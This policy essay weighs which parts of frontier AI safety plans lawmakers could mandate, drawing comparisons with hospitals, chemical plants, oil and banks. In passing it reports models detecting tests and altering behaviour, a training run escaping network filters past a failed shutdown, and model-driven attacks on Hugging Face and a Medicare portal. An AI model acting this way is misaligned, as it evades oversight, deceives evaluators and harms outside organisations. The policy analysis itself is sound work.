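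Credit Suisse came closer to testing a living will for a global bank. Swiss law required the bank to plan for its recovery and for keeping its essential Swiss business open, while FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, prepared a plan for resolving the whole group. Credit Suisse also filed plans for its American operations, including one in July 2015, according to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016).

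On 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS, the country's largest bank, to take over Credit Suisse instead of using Credit Suisse's resolution plan. The government guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses, and FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, wiped out about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse bonds. In October 2023 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, concluded that the resolution plan had been a workable alternative, but the Swiss authorities had feared that using it could set off a wider crisis. Even a plan that regulators consider ready may go unused if they don't trust it enough when a bank is failing.

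### Tougher rules, then looser ones

In 2024 the FDIC strengthened its rule for insured banks, citing the three American failures as evidence that planning mattered. It eased the requirements in 2025 and said it would propose making the changes permanent, according to regreport.info's *Resolution planning requirements eased in 2025 will be proposed as permanent* (2025). In June 2026 it proposed a much larger revision. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the proposal would not change living wills under section 165(d).

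The proposal would raise the threshold for the insured-bank rule from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, reducing the number of banks covered from 48 to 32, according to KPMG's *Resolution Submissions* (2026). Banks as large as the three that failed would still have to file. The FDIC would also remove more than half of the required content and focus on operational information it could use after a failure (Cleary Gottlieb, *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions*, 2026). The agency has complained that the current system produces "lengthy narrative plans" (Seay, 2026).

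Shorter filings make sense for a rule under which the FDIC will run the failed bank. It needs to know which computer systems the bank uses and who can operate them more than it needs to know how the bank would sell itself. But KPMG reports that the proposal would also end the FDIC's power to find a plan not credible, and the related enforcement powers. The FDIC could still penalise a bank for leaving out required information, but not for submitting a complete plan that would not work.

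## The arguments for and against a statutory duty

The table compares the nine cases covered so far. The row on schools describes the American states, and the row on chemical plants describes the federal programme unless otherwise noted. The exercises column lists only rehearsals that a law requires.

| Case | Who writes the plan | Who judges it | Sanction | Exercises | Publication | Evidence on outcomes |
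|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers' voluntary plans | Developer | Developer, and outsiders it invites | Criticism | None | Developer decides | None; researchers have scored only documents |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Nobody judges quality; the attorney general can act on breaches | Up to $1 million per violation | None among the main duties | Yes, with redactions | None yet |
| EU AI Act and code | Developer | AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; orders to reduce a risk | None among the main duties | At most a summary | None yet |
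| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Developer, above a federal minimum | Licensed assessors, for the largest developers | Up to $1 million a day; suspension of a model | None among the main duties | Yes, with redactions | None; not law |
| Hospitals and nursing homes | Facility | State inspectors, who mostly check paperwork | Up to loss of Medicare payments | One or two a year | Not required | Compliance did not predict deaths in nursing homes |
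| Schools | School or district | Varies; in Arizona, nobody | Varies, often none | Drills in most states | Varies | None on deaths or injuries |
| Chemical plants | Plant | EPA can inspect but does not approve | Penalties | Some plants | Partly; worst cases in reading rooms | Best of the nine, but from state laws and a voluntary code |
| Offshore oil | Operator | Outside auditors and the regulator | Up to loss of the right to operate | For spill plans | Not generally | An approved plan failed badly; later gains have no comparison group |
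| Large banks | Bank | Federal Reserve and FDIC | Growth limits, then forced sales | None | Short public section | Banks fixed rejected plans; none has failed since |

In all nine cases the organisation writes its own plan, so the rules differ mainly in what other people can do about a bad plan. The best evidence for a mandate comes from state pollution laws. Bank regulators review plans most strictly, but no failure has tested the plans they accepted. There is almost no evidence yet from AI. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

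### Competition and withdrawn promises

The main argument for a statutory duty is that competition pushes developers to weaken their voluntary commitments. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it warned that without such a law developers "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety programmes. Five months later it dropped its own pledge to pause, giving competition as the main reason. Precautions can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, and a rival that skips such monitoring can spend the money on training.

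But a law protects careful developers from being undercut only if it requires expensive precautions. Under SB 53, a developer with a demanding plan can still lose business to one that promises little. The "level playing field" in Anthropic's endorsement applies only to what developers disclose, and doesn't extend to their safeguards.

A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise whenever it likes. SaferAI's researchers found that some developers seemed to have weakened their commitments without explanation. SB 53 now requires an explanation, though developers can still abandon many of their practices if they give one. Anthropic says this kind of law stops developers from doing so "quietly".

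SB 53 does keep some risks in Anthropic's safety plans. Williams and Freund note that the company's rewritten voluntary policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks. Both fall within the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and Anthropic covers them in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate plan it wrote to comply with the law.

Opponents can point out that laws change too, as the chemical safety rules have done repeatedly since 2017. But a government usually has to propose a repeal in public and hear objections, while a company can rewrite its policy in a board meeting.

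### Harm to outsiders and information for officials

Companies have less reason to prevent harm to others than harm to themselves. The clearest example is the chemical industry's voluntary code, whose members' plants had fewer accidents but polluted more than comparable plants. An AI catastrophe would also hurt the developer, which gives it some reason to be careful, but most of the victims would be people who never bought its product or agreed to the risk.

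Officials also need information that only developers have. California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of withholding much of what he asked for after the Hugging Face attack. A legislature could meet this need by requiring incident reports and giving officials a right to inspect, without requiring a plan. But a plan makes both more useful, because officials can compare what a company did with what it said it would do.

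### Would a law freeze immature practice?

AI safety planning is new. More than half of the companies with a plan by late 2025 had announced theirs that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Many of the plans did not connect a model's abilities to the real-world harm they might cause. A law that copied these plans could make every developer repeat the same mistakes.

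A statutory duty could lock in misplaced security priorities. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says the old version pushed staff to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave the company's network. He worries that they neglected duller security work that would have helped against many more kinds of attack. If a statute had required the same focus, Anthropic could not have corrected it by revising its policy.

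Karnofsky also gives evidence for firm commitments. He believes that Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse became much harder to defeat than they would have been without the policy. Many departments had to cooperate, and a public target gave them a reason to. He concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

The risk of locking bad practice into law is therefore greatest for rules that prescribe a technical measure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

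### Paper plans

The older cases support this objection more than any other. Oil companies filed spill plans that discussed walruses, and staff at many Arizona schools could not describe their role in a lockdown. Karnofsky warns that employees at AI companies may similarly work hard to meet the letter of a rule they consider unreasonable while ignoring its purpose.

However, SaferAI's low scores suggest that voluntary plans can be just as empty. A mandate at least allows someone to reject a bad plan, and most of the banks whose plans both regulators rejected in 2016 soon fixed the problems. The objection is strong against a law that only requires a check that the documents exist, but weaker against one that funds qualified people to read them and test the equipment.

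### Costs, and who shapes the rules

Compliance usually costs a small company more in proportion to its size. If writing and auditing a plan costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. California's legislators added SB 53's revenue threshold to avoid overburdening start-ups, according to the Assembly's analysis of an early version of the bill.

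Large developers can also influence the content of a law. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while those that resembled existing industry practice had passed. California's and New York's bills both lost their requirements for outside evaluation, New York's after fierce opposition. Karnofsky says regulation can much more easily require what developers already do. If so, how strong a law can be depends partly on whether companies improve their own practices.

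However, the California Legislature's analysis lists three advocacy groups as sponsors of SB 53 (Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project), so industry did not simply write the bill itself.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get around other organisations' security. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might help prevent a catastrophe but could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI had already expanded its monitoring, so the new duty would probably cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. Legislators can still accept a good proposal from a company that stands to benefit, but they should ask what the company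 left out.

### Can public bodies judge a plan?

Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that oversight depends on the overseer being able to evaluate what it oversees. Nursing home inspectors lacked the expertise to do this, and the FDIC lacked the staff to supervise banks that failed in 2023. AI may be even harder to oversee, because recent models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Published test results may therefore not show how a model behaves elsewhere.

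Rost compares six ways of governing AI, from criminal sentencing software to voluntary commitments by frontier developers. He rates accountability as strong at the US Food and Drug Administration, whose reviewers can still assess most of the narrow AI systems in medical devices. He finds that disclosure helps less as AI systems become more capable. But he made all the ratings himself, and he accepts that his six cases cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from the effect of weaker institutions.

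If officials cannot tell whether a model is safe, the developer may not be able to either, and that shared uncertainty is a poor reason to leave the decision to the company that profits from the release. Inspectors can also discover many failures without special knowledge of models. They can check whether staff ran the promised test, whether anyone read the monitoring alerts, and whether an employee on night duty can shut the system down. The government would still need specialists to judge thresholds and test results.

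### Security and free speech

A published plan might help an attacker, but a law can require disclosure to the government without full publication, as the EU's code does. The agency that receives the plans then has to protect valuable secrets, and the public has to trust its judgement.

In the United States the objection is also constitutional, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak. In 1985 the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against parts of two state laws that went further. One, challenged in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The other, challenged in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, required online businesses to assess the risk that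 children would see harmful material.

A developer could argue that its view of catastrophic risk is also a disputed opinion. The state could answer that those laws concerned lawful speech by the companies' users, while a safety plan describes the testing and security of the company's own product. A duty to report which tests the developer ran should be easier to defend than a duty to say how likely a catastrophe is. Keeping the plan confidential might not overcome the developer's objection, because the assessments in the *NetChoice* case went only to officials.

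One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that penalties for misleading statements give companies a reason to avoid mentioning catastrophic risk at all. Another replies that the penalty is still worthwhile if the law also makes companies publish detailed information. The first answers that required documents don't affect interviews and blog posts, where a company can always stay silent. SB 53's good-faith exemption should reduce the incentive to stay silent, but a cautious lawyer may still advise an executive to say less.

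### Liability instead of planning

Some critics would rather make developers pay for the harm they cause than have officials judge their plans. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues for strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful. Developers would then focus on making their systems safe rather than on meeting a list of requirements. This also avoids much of the capacity problem, because officials don't have to assess safeguards in advance.

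Liability can fail to deter a developer because a catastrophe can cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and a $5 billion safeguard would remove that risk. The safeguard would save the public an expected $10 billion. But the company can lose only its $100 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion, so it does better without the safeguard. The legal scholar Steven Shavell made this general point in 1984 in comparing liability with safety regulation.

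LawAI's commentary partly answers this by including smaller incidents that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely. If courts awarded heavy damages for these near misses, developers would have to pay while they still could. But a catastrophe may come without a smaller incident first, and victims of a bioweapon attack might struggle to prove which model helped the attacker.

Planning duties and liability can also support each other. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* points out that published plans could help a court decide what counts as reasonable care. But the same evidence might protect a careless company if the whole industry's plans are weak. Lawfare makes this argument about another California AI law, noting that companies have little reason to exceed minimum standards if common practice defines what is reasonable.

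### The incentive to promise less

If a law punishes a developer only for breaking its own plan, the developer can gain by promising less, as Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts. Suppose a developer is considering a promise to hold back any model that fails an outside test of its biological filter. The promise would be worth $5 million to the company because it would reassure customers. The next model has a 10% chance of failing, and holding it back would cost the company $100 million. Breaking the promise would cost it $20 million in lost trust. Delaying a failing model would spare the public $300 million in expected harm, so the public would be better off if the developer made the promise and kept it.

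| Rule | Value to the developer of promising | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| No law | $5m − 10% × $20m = $3m | Promises, then breaks the promise if the model fails |
| Follow your own plan; $1 million fine | $5m − 10% × $21m = $2.9m | The same |
| Follow your own plan; $200 million fine | $5m − 10% × $100m = −$5m | Makes no promise |
| The plan must include this promise; $200 million fine | −$5m, but it has no choice | Promises and keeps it |

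The small fine doesn't change what the developer does, and the large one leads it to drop the promise. A developer whose customers care more about safety might still make the promise, in this example if their trust were worth more than $10 million. For other developers, higher fines help only if the law also controls what the plan must contain.

Two accusations against OpenAI, neither of them an official finding, show why a company might prefer vague wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its plan required for high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI rejected that reading but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. In September the group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with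 latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). Anyone can check whether a document has been published, but a dispute about an ambiguous safeguard can continue for months.

Anthropic keeps two plans. It describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as the one for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice that may go further. Separating them lets the company experiment with ambitious goals without risking a fine for each one it misses. But the promise the public values most may then be in the document that is harder to enforce.

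Requiring minimum content is the most direct remedy, as the last row of the table shows. Outside review helps if the reviewer can reject a weak plan. From 2028, independent auditors in Illinois will check each year whether developers comply with their plans, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. They would not fault a developer for releasing a model if its plan never promised to hold one back.

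The law could also limit how a developer weakens its plan. For example, a weaker version might take effect only 60 days after publication, or might not apply to models already in training. The developer in the example could not then delete its promise on the day its model failed the test. But developers may promise less if promises are harder to withdraw, so this remedy too depends on the law setting minimum content for plans. A regulator would need the power to allow urgent changes, because some old commitments will turn out to be mistakes.

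*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests another way to make promises less risky for developers. A developer that finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it promptly and fixes it could receive a lower penalty. The proposal excludes some serious cases and cases of bad faith.

### How large are the fines?

The table compares the maximum fine for one violation under California's SB 53 with the EU's maximum, treating one euro as one dollar. SB 53's fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the first developer in the table is just above that threshold.

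| | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum | $1 million (0.2% of revenue) | $1 million (0.002%) |
| Time needed to earn that much | About 17.5 hours | About 10.5 minutes |
| EU's maximum | $15 million (3%) | $1.5 billion (3%) |

California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to fine the larger developer as much as the EU could for one. The deterrent is weaker still if a violation might go undetected. If the chance of being caught is 50%, the expected fine for one violation is at most $500,000 in California and $750 million in the EU.

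Suppose the larger developer spends $1 billion on computing that it ought to monitor. If monitoring adds 20% to that cost, skipping it would save $200 million. California's fine would hardly deter the developer, while the EU's could outweigh the saving. But because the EU's fine is a percentage of revenue, it is a weaker deterrent for a developer that spends far more than it earns. If the smaller developer also spent $1 billion on computing, it would save the same $200 million and risk an EU fine of only $15 million. An order to withhold the model would deter it much more.

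### How far the comparisons apply to AI

AI changes much faster than a hospital or an oil platform. A nursing home can review its plan every year, but an AI developer's plan may be out of date when the company finishes training its next model. This favours reviews triggered by a new model or a serious incident, and an agency that can revise its requirements without waiting for the legislature. It also counts against copying the bank regulators' 12-month review, which might not finish until after the developer has replaced the model.

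The small number of developers lets officials compare every plan, but it also gives each company more influence, since the government may depend on a few firms for expertise and for the technology itself. Researchers will also find it harder to measure whether a mandate works, because they will have only a dozen developers to compare, while Bennear had thousands of factories.

There is also no long record of AI catastrophes to help estimate risks or check a plan's assumptions. Developers and officials will have to learn more from near misses and exercises, and be suspicious of precise claims about rare disasters.

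## Which components to mandate

A legislature doesn't have to accept or reject a safety plan as a single package. It can write the deadline for an incident report into the statute and leave the choice of a biological test to the developer. Five tests help to decide how to treat each component:

- Can an outsider check whether the developer complied?
- Is there a settled practice for the law to copy?
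- Would the harm fall mainly on people outside the company?
- Will the rule still make sense as models change?
- What would a mistaken rule cost?

Whether to legislate at all depends mostly on harm to outsiders, because companies already have reasons to prevent harm to themselves. How exact the law can be depends on whether compliance can be checked, whether practice is settled, and how quickly the field is changing. Close cases depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Requiring a needless phone call to a regulator wastes an hour, while an unnecessary ban could keep a useful model off the market for months.

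### Principles and rules

*From Principles to Rules*, a handbook chapter by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), distinguishes two kinds of requirement. A principle sets a goal, such as keeping risk acceptable, and lets the developer decide how to reach it. A rule specifies the behaviour, such as testing for dangerous abilities with a particular protocol. Rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues treat the two as ends of a scale and decide separately how specific each requirement should be.

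A requirement that is too specific is likely to misfire. How specific it can be depends on how well people understand the risk and whether anyone knows what would reduce it. The next question is whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should write the details. Whoever writes them needs expertise, a quick way to update the text, and interests that match the public's.

They applied this method to nine practices from a 2023 British government paper. They thought the law could be quite specific about what developers must report, because governments know roughly what to ask for and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. They thought security requirements should be moderately specific. They wanted only general requirements for capability thresholds, evaluations and measures against misuse, because best practice did not yet exist.

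They therefore recommend starting with principles, overseeing closely how developers apply them, and urgently building regulators' expertise. More detailed rules would follow as practice matures. American nuclear regulation instead moved from detailed rules towards principles, but its regulators began with more expertise than the industry, while AI regulators have less than AI developers.

The recommendation assumes that judging a safety measure is much easier than designing one. Experience with older regimes supports this assumption only where the people judging were well qualified, as bank regulators were in 2016 and some nursing home inspectors were not. Schuett and colleagues also accept that developers' poor incentives don't clearly favour either principles or rules. A company that would interpret a principle selfishly might also look for gaps in a rule.

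Lawmakers have since followed parts of this advice. California's SB 53 sets specific requirements for reports and general ones for safeguards, but it gives officials little power to oversee how developers apply the general ones. The EU comes closest to the full recommendation, because its AI Office can overrule a developer's judgement. In September 2026 California's governor signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent evaluations and audits, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

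### Duties a statute can spell out now

The duty to publish a plan and follow it is the easiest to justify. California already requires both, twelve companies have published plans, and anyone can check whether a plan is online. The state pollution laws of the 1990s suggest that even loose planning duties can work. The main objection is that fines for broken promises lead developers to promise less, so the law also has to list subjects the plan must cover.

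Naming one responsible officer places almost no burden on a company. SB 53 requires the plan to describe internal governance but does not require the company to make one person accountable. Since 2013, offshore oil operators have had to name a person with final authority over work. But during the Uvalde school shooting, the commander named in the school district's policy did not take command, so an AI law should require a deputy and make both people take part in exercises. The officer also needs the authority to stop a training run, because otherwise the appointment may only provide someone to blame.

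Incident reports do well on all five tests, although lawmakers disagree about deadlines and definitions. California allows 15 days for most reports, while New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A report to a state agency may not reach the victim, so the law should also require prompt notice to the affected organisation. After its agents breached a Medicare statistics portal, OpenAI took 84 days to tell Services Australia, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*.

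If the law defined incidents very broadly and developers had to report each one within three days, officials might miss the serious ones. Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reports that companies and researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of which have caused no real-world harm. China's 2025 emergency guidelines for generative AI sort incidents into four levels of severity, according to Zhang and colleagues. A law could require quick reports of the most severe incidents and a quarterly count of the rest.

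Whistleblower protection has to come from a statute, because a company's promise not to punish its staff is hard to rely on. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI now lets any employee flag a model's misbehaviour and ask for it to be published, but technical staff make the decision. SB 53 protects employees who work on risk, but not contractors, and the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. Offshore workers can report dangers directly to their regulator. This is a better approach because someone outside the safety team may be the first to notice a danger.

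David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, thinks the problem is more fundamental than particular rules or laws. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes him as saying that "we need to talk about culture", and adds that people determined to game a rule will find a way. A statute can't create a good culture, but it can make it safer for employees to object when the culture is bad.

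Neither SB 53 nor the EU's code requires a developer to give notice before it weakens its safety plan. A US agency normally has to publish a proposal before it weakens a chemical safety rule, and requiring developers to announce changes 60 days before they take effect would give the public a similar warning. Compliance would be easy to check, and the requirement would not depend on any particular technology. It should apply only to changes that weaken commitments, and a regulator should be able to waive it.

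### Duties for the plan to work out

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models, while SB 53 mainly requires them to describe how they do it. In the United States, OpenAI wants Congress to set testing standards. Schuett and colleagues advise against a detailed testing regime for now, because the techniques for drawing out hidden abilities differ between models, and each model's developer knows them best. Food safety regulators let each plant analyse its own hazards for a similar reason. A fixed official test could also become useless if models learn to recognise it. The law can still require evaluations before release and before extensive internal use, and let officials see the raw results.

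Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This body could write tests faster than a legislature. But Schuett and colleagues warn against relying on a standards body that industry dominates, so a regulator should keep the power to reject the body's standards.

Capability thresholds are harder to settle. The EU's code requires measurable tiers, while SB 53 only requires developers to describe their thresholds. Anthropic found its own thresholds hard to apply, but METR's policy director feared that giving up clear thresholds could let risk rise gradually without anyone reacting, according to Zhang and colleagues. Under the chemical rules, regulators set the worst-case assumptions and each plant does its own analysis. As a similar compromise for AI, an agency could set the highest permissible threshold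 for each major risk, and developers could choose a lower one.

The EU's code is also a useful starting point for rules on securing model weights. It describes the attackers that a company must withstand and leaves most of the choice of defences to the company. Government security experts know a lot about such attackers, so Schuett and colleagues think regulators could write fairly specific requirements. Because a minimum level of protection doesn't prescribe a particular defence, it is also less likely to cause the misplaced priorities that Karnofsky describes at Anthropic.

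Developers' legal duties should cover internal deployment more broadly than current laws clearly require. SB 53 requires plans to cover the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with that law, covers internal models only "in some cases". European officials disagree about whether the AI Act applies to testing. But the model that attacked Hugging Face was being tested when it harmed people outside the company that developed it.

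OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools, and it trains those models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These measures are only months old, so it is too early to require them by law. A law can instead require developers' safety plans to cover training and testing, much as some chemical plants must carry out a safety check before they change a process.

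### Two kinds of audit

Auditors can check whether a developer followed its plan (a compliance audit) or whether the plan would keep people safe if the developer followed it (an adequacy audit). A developer that sets its biological threshold far too high could pass a compliance audit but fail an adequacy audit. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) makes a similar distinction between a plan's effectiveness and the company's adherence to it.

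Compliance audits are ready for a mandate. Illinois will require them from 2028, and offshore operators already use accredited outside firms for their audits. Businesses opposed them in California, but OpenAI now wants Congress to require independent assessments. The regulator could choose the auditor and bill the developer, which would reduce the auditor's temptation to be lenient.

Whether a plan is adequate is much more a matter of opinion. The rubric uses 21 indicators and grades from A to F, but by its own account many of its criteria are hard to measure objectively and scores may be inconsistent. Even two experienced bank regulators disagreed about Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley in 2016. The FRONTIER Act would have licensed private assessors judge adequacy. A safer first step is to let a public regulator reject an inadequate plan, provided it gives reasons and the developer can appeal,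 while private assessors develop their methods under voluntary agreements.

### Emergency response

Developers' plans are weakest on what happens after a safeguard fails. Zhang and colleagues compare the plans with the four phases in China's emergency law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Thresholds, tests and planned safeguards belong to the first two phases, so response and recovery need additional measures.

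Zhang and colleagues recommend that China make safety plans compulsory, and they suggest measures for handling incidents. Developers and authorities would have dedicated channels for reporting incidents. During an incident, a company could call on outside experts it had vetted in advance, and cloud providers could cut off the hardware that a runaway model was using. Afterwards, investigators would look for causes without blaming individuals. Staff would also rehearse past incidents and near misses in regular tabletop exercises.

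They still care more about prevention than response. They compare prevention to fire-resistant building codes and response to fire escapes, but building codes commonly require fire escapes too.

A failure at OpenAI shows why a written response plan is not enough. On 20 September 2026 a model in training got around the company's network filters and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand, Tom's Hardware reports. The company needed to test the shutdown itself, because participants in a tabletop exercise could have assumed that it worked and might well have missed the fault.

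OpenAI has since built a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An inspector could time that. But the 35 seconds start when someone gives the instruction, and in September up to 18 minutes passed before anyone acknowledged the alert. A law should make developers measure the whole interval, from the model's first forbidden action to its last.

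Lawmakers now have some existing practices to copy. In October 2026 three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, which The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the government's new term for AI.) The agencies recommend that developers have a shutdown policy that also covers monitor failures, preserve the model and its environment for investigators, and check that logs, monitors and shutdown controls work before restarting. The practices draw on existing guidance for cyber incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, so much of this should be familiar to security staff.

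*From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a playbook for released models that assigns roles and communication channels in advance and defines triggers such as unusual patterns of use. The contact list is the least burdensome part to mandate. BP's oil spill plan contained wrong phone numbers and listed an expert who had died, and a developer could avoid both errors by calling everyone on its list each quarter.

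Exercises are more expensive, and the wording of the duty matters more. The table shows how one clause, "rehearse a serious incident with outside responders", could be written as three kinds of law.

| Legal form | Possible wording | How a careless developer could comply |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Publish each year whether you rehearsed a serious incident with outside responders, and what you learned | Publish the word "no" |
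| Planning mandate | Explain in your plan how and how often you will rehearse a serious incident with outside responders, and follow the plan | Promise a one-hour discussion with a consultant every three years |
| Prescriptive rule | Every 12 months, rehearse a loss of control or a theft of weights with the state emergency agency and your cloud provider; stop a running model during the exercise; send the agency your findings and a date for fixing each fault | Rehearse an easy scenario and report that it went well |

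The disclosure duty would embarrass companies that never rehearse but would not make them start. The planning mandate lets each developer design its own exercise, which could be suitable or useless. The prescriptive rule is the easiest to check, and it should remain useful as models change because it doesn't depend on how they work.

Requiring the exercise would also cost little, even if it proved to be a mistake. If 60 people spent two days on it at $2,000 per person per day, it would cost $240,000, or about 0.05% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million.

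The best version would require by law a yearly exercise, outside participants and a live shutdown, and would let the agency choose the scenario so that the developer can't pick an easy one. States should accept each other's exercises, or responders and developers could spend much of the year repeating them. The live shutdown should be done where a mistake cannot affect other people's computers. Someone also has to fix the problems an exercise reveals, which did not happen after the police exercise in Manchester.

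No AI law described here includes such an exercise among its main duties, and the federal agencies have kept their practices voluntary. Evidence from hospitals and schools shows that exercises reveal faults, but not that they save lives. Exercises also can't solve every problem, since a shutdown switch does not affect a stolen copy of a model. The plan should therefore state which response steps the developer has tested and which it only hopes will work.

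### A duty to pause

A duty to pause could prevent the most harm, but it would also be the most damaging requirement to apply by mistake. Under the EU's code, a signatory may not proceed while it finds the risks unacceptable, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model. Britain goes further with oil platforms, which cannot operate until a regulator accepts their safety case. Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause because a developer that stops alone may let careless rivals take the lead. A law would address much of that concern by binding every developer in the country, but it would not bind rivals abroad.

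Companies sometimes stop even when no law requires them to. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It later held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In both cases, OpenAI decided what would count as safe enough to continue.

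The law could require a developer's plan to state when the developer will stop training, who decides, and what evidence is needed before restarting. A statute that instead stopped training automatically at a fixed level of ability would depend on thresholds that nobody can yet measure well, and it would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. An official should be able to order a temporary stop in an emergency, subject to quick court review.

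### Safety cases

A safety case would combine many of these components into one argument that a model is safe enough. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's ideal is documentation as thorough as a safety case, but it considers this a distant goal because each new level of AI ability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

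OpenAI's guidelines include attacking its own test environments to find gaps, keeping records that a model cannot alter, and automatically pausing a run when a monitor detects serious misbehaviour. They cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In his post on the cancelled Astra release, thezvi doubts the proposal would be enough but thinks fully carrying it out would be a great improvement.

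In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineering specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also criticize most proposals for AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to release. An aircraft engine's safety depends on careful decisions throughout its design as well as on successful test flights. They want the safety case to begin with development and continue until the developer retires the model. OpenAI's guidelines start earlier than many proposals but still cover only one part of a model's life.

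Feakins and colleagues also warn against turning safety cases into fixed standards, because each argument has to fit its own system. They fear "paper safety", in which writers merely confirm what they already believed, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft. A law should therefore require a written argument, supported by evidence, without prescribing its format. The EU's model report already meets much of this requirement. The law should not make release depend on a regulator accepting the safety case until the regulator has enough experts to reject a bad one.

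### Which developers to cover

Schuett and colleagues would limit close oversight to companies that build frontier systems, but a law still has to define which companies those are. Computing power is a better entry test than capability, provided officials can add smaller models that prove dangerous, as they can in the EU. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wants "capability-based" regulation, which would target danger more directly. But a developer learns what its model can do only by testing it, and a developer that tests badly might never discover that the law applies. Before training starts, though, it knows roughly how much computing power it will use.

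Revenue is a poor measure of danger or ability to pay. If planning and audits cost $5 million a year, they would add only 0.5% to the costs of a start-up that spends $1 billion on training. Yet if the start-up had no revenue, neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would require it to write a plan.

The British terrorism law has two tiers of duties, and an AI law could do the same. Every frontier developer would have to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and test its shutdown controls. Frontier developers that spend heavily on AI, regardless of their revenue, would also need full safety plans, audits and exercises with outside responders.

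### How the components sort

The table is a judgement based on the five tests, not a finding from any one study.

| Treatment | Component | What the law would require |
|---|---|---|
| Fix in law | Plan | Publish it with limited redactions, send the regulator the full text, and follow it |
| | Responsible officer | Name one person and a deputy with authority to stop a run |
| | Incident reports | Meet deadlines based on severity and notify affected organisations |
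| | Whistleblowers | Protect all staff and contractors |
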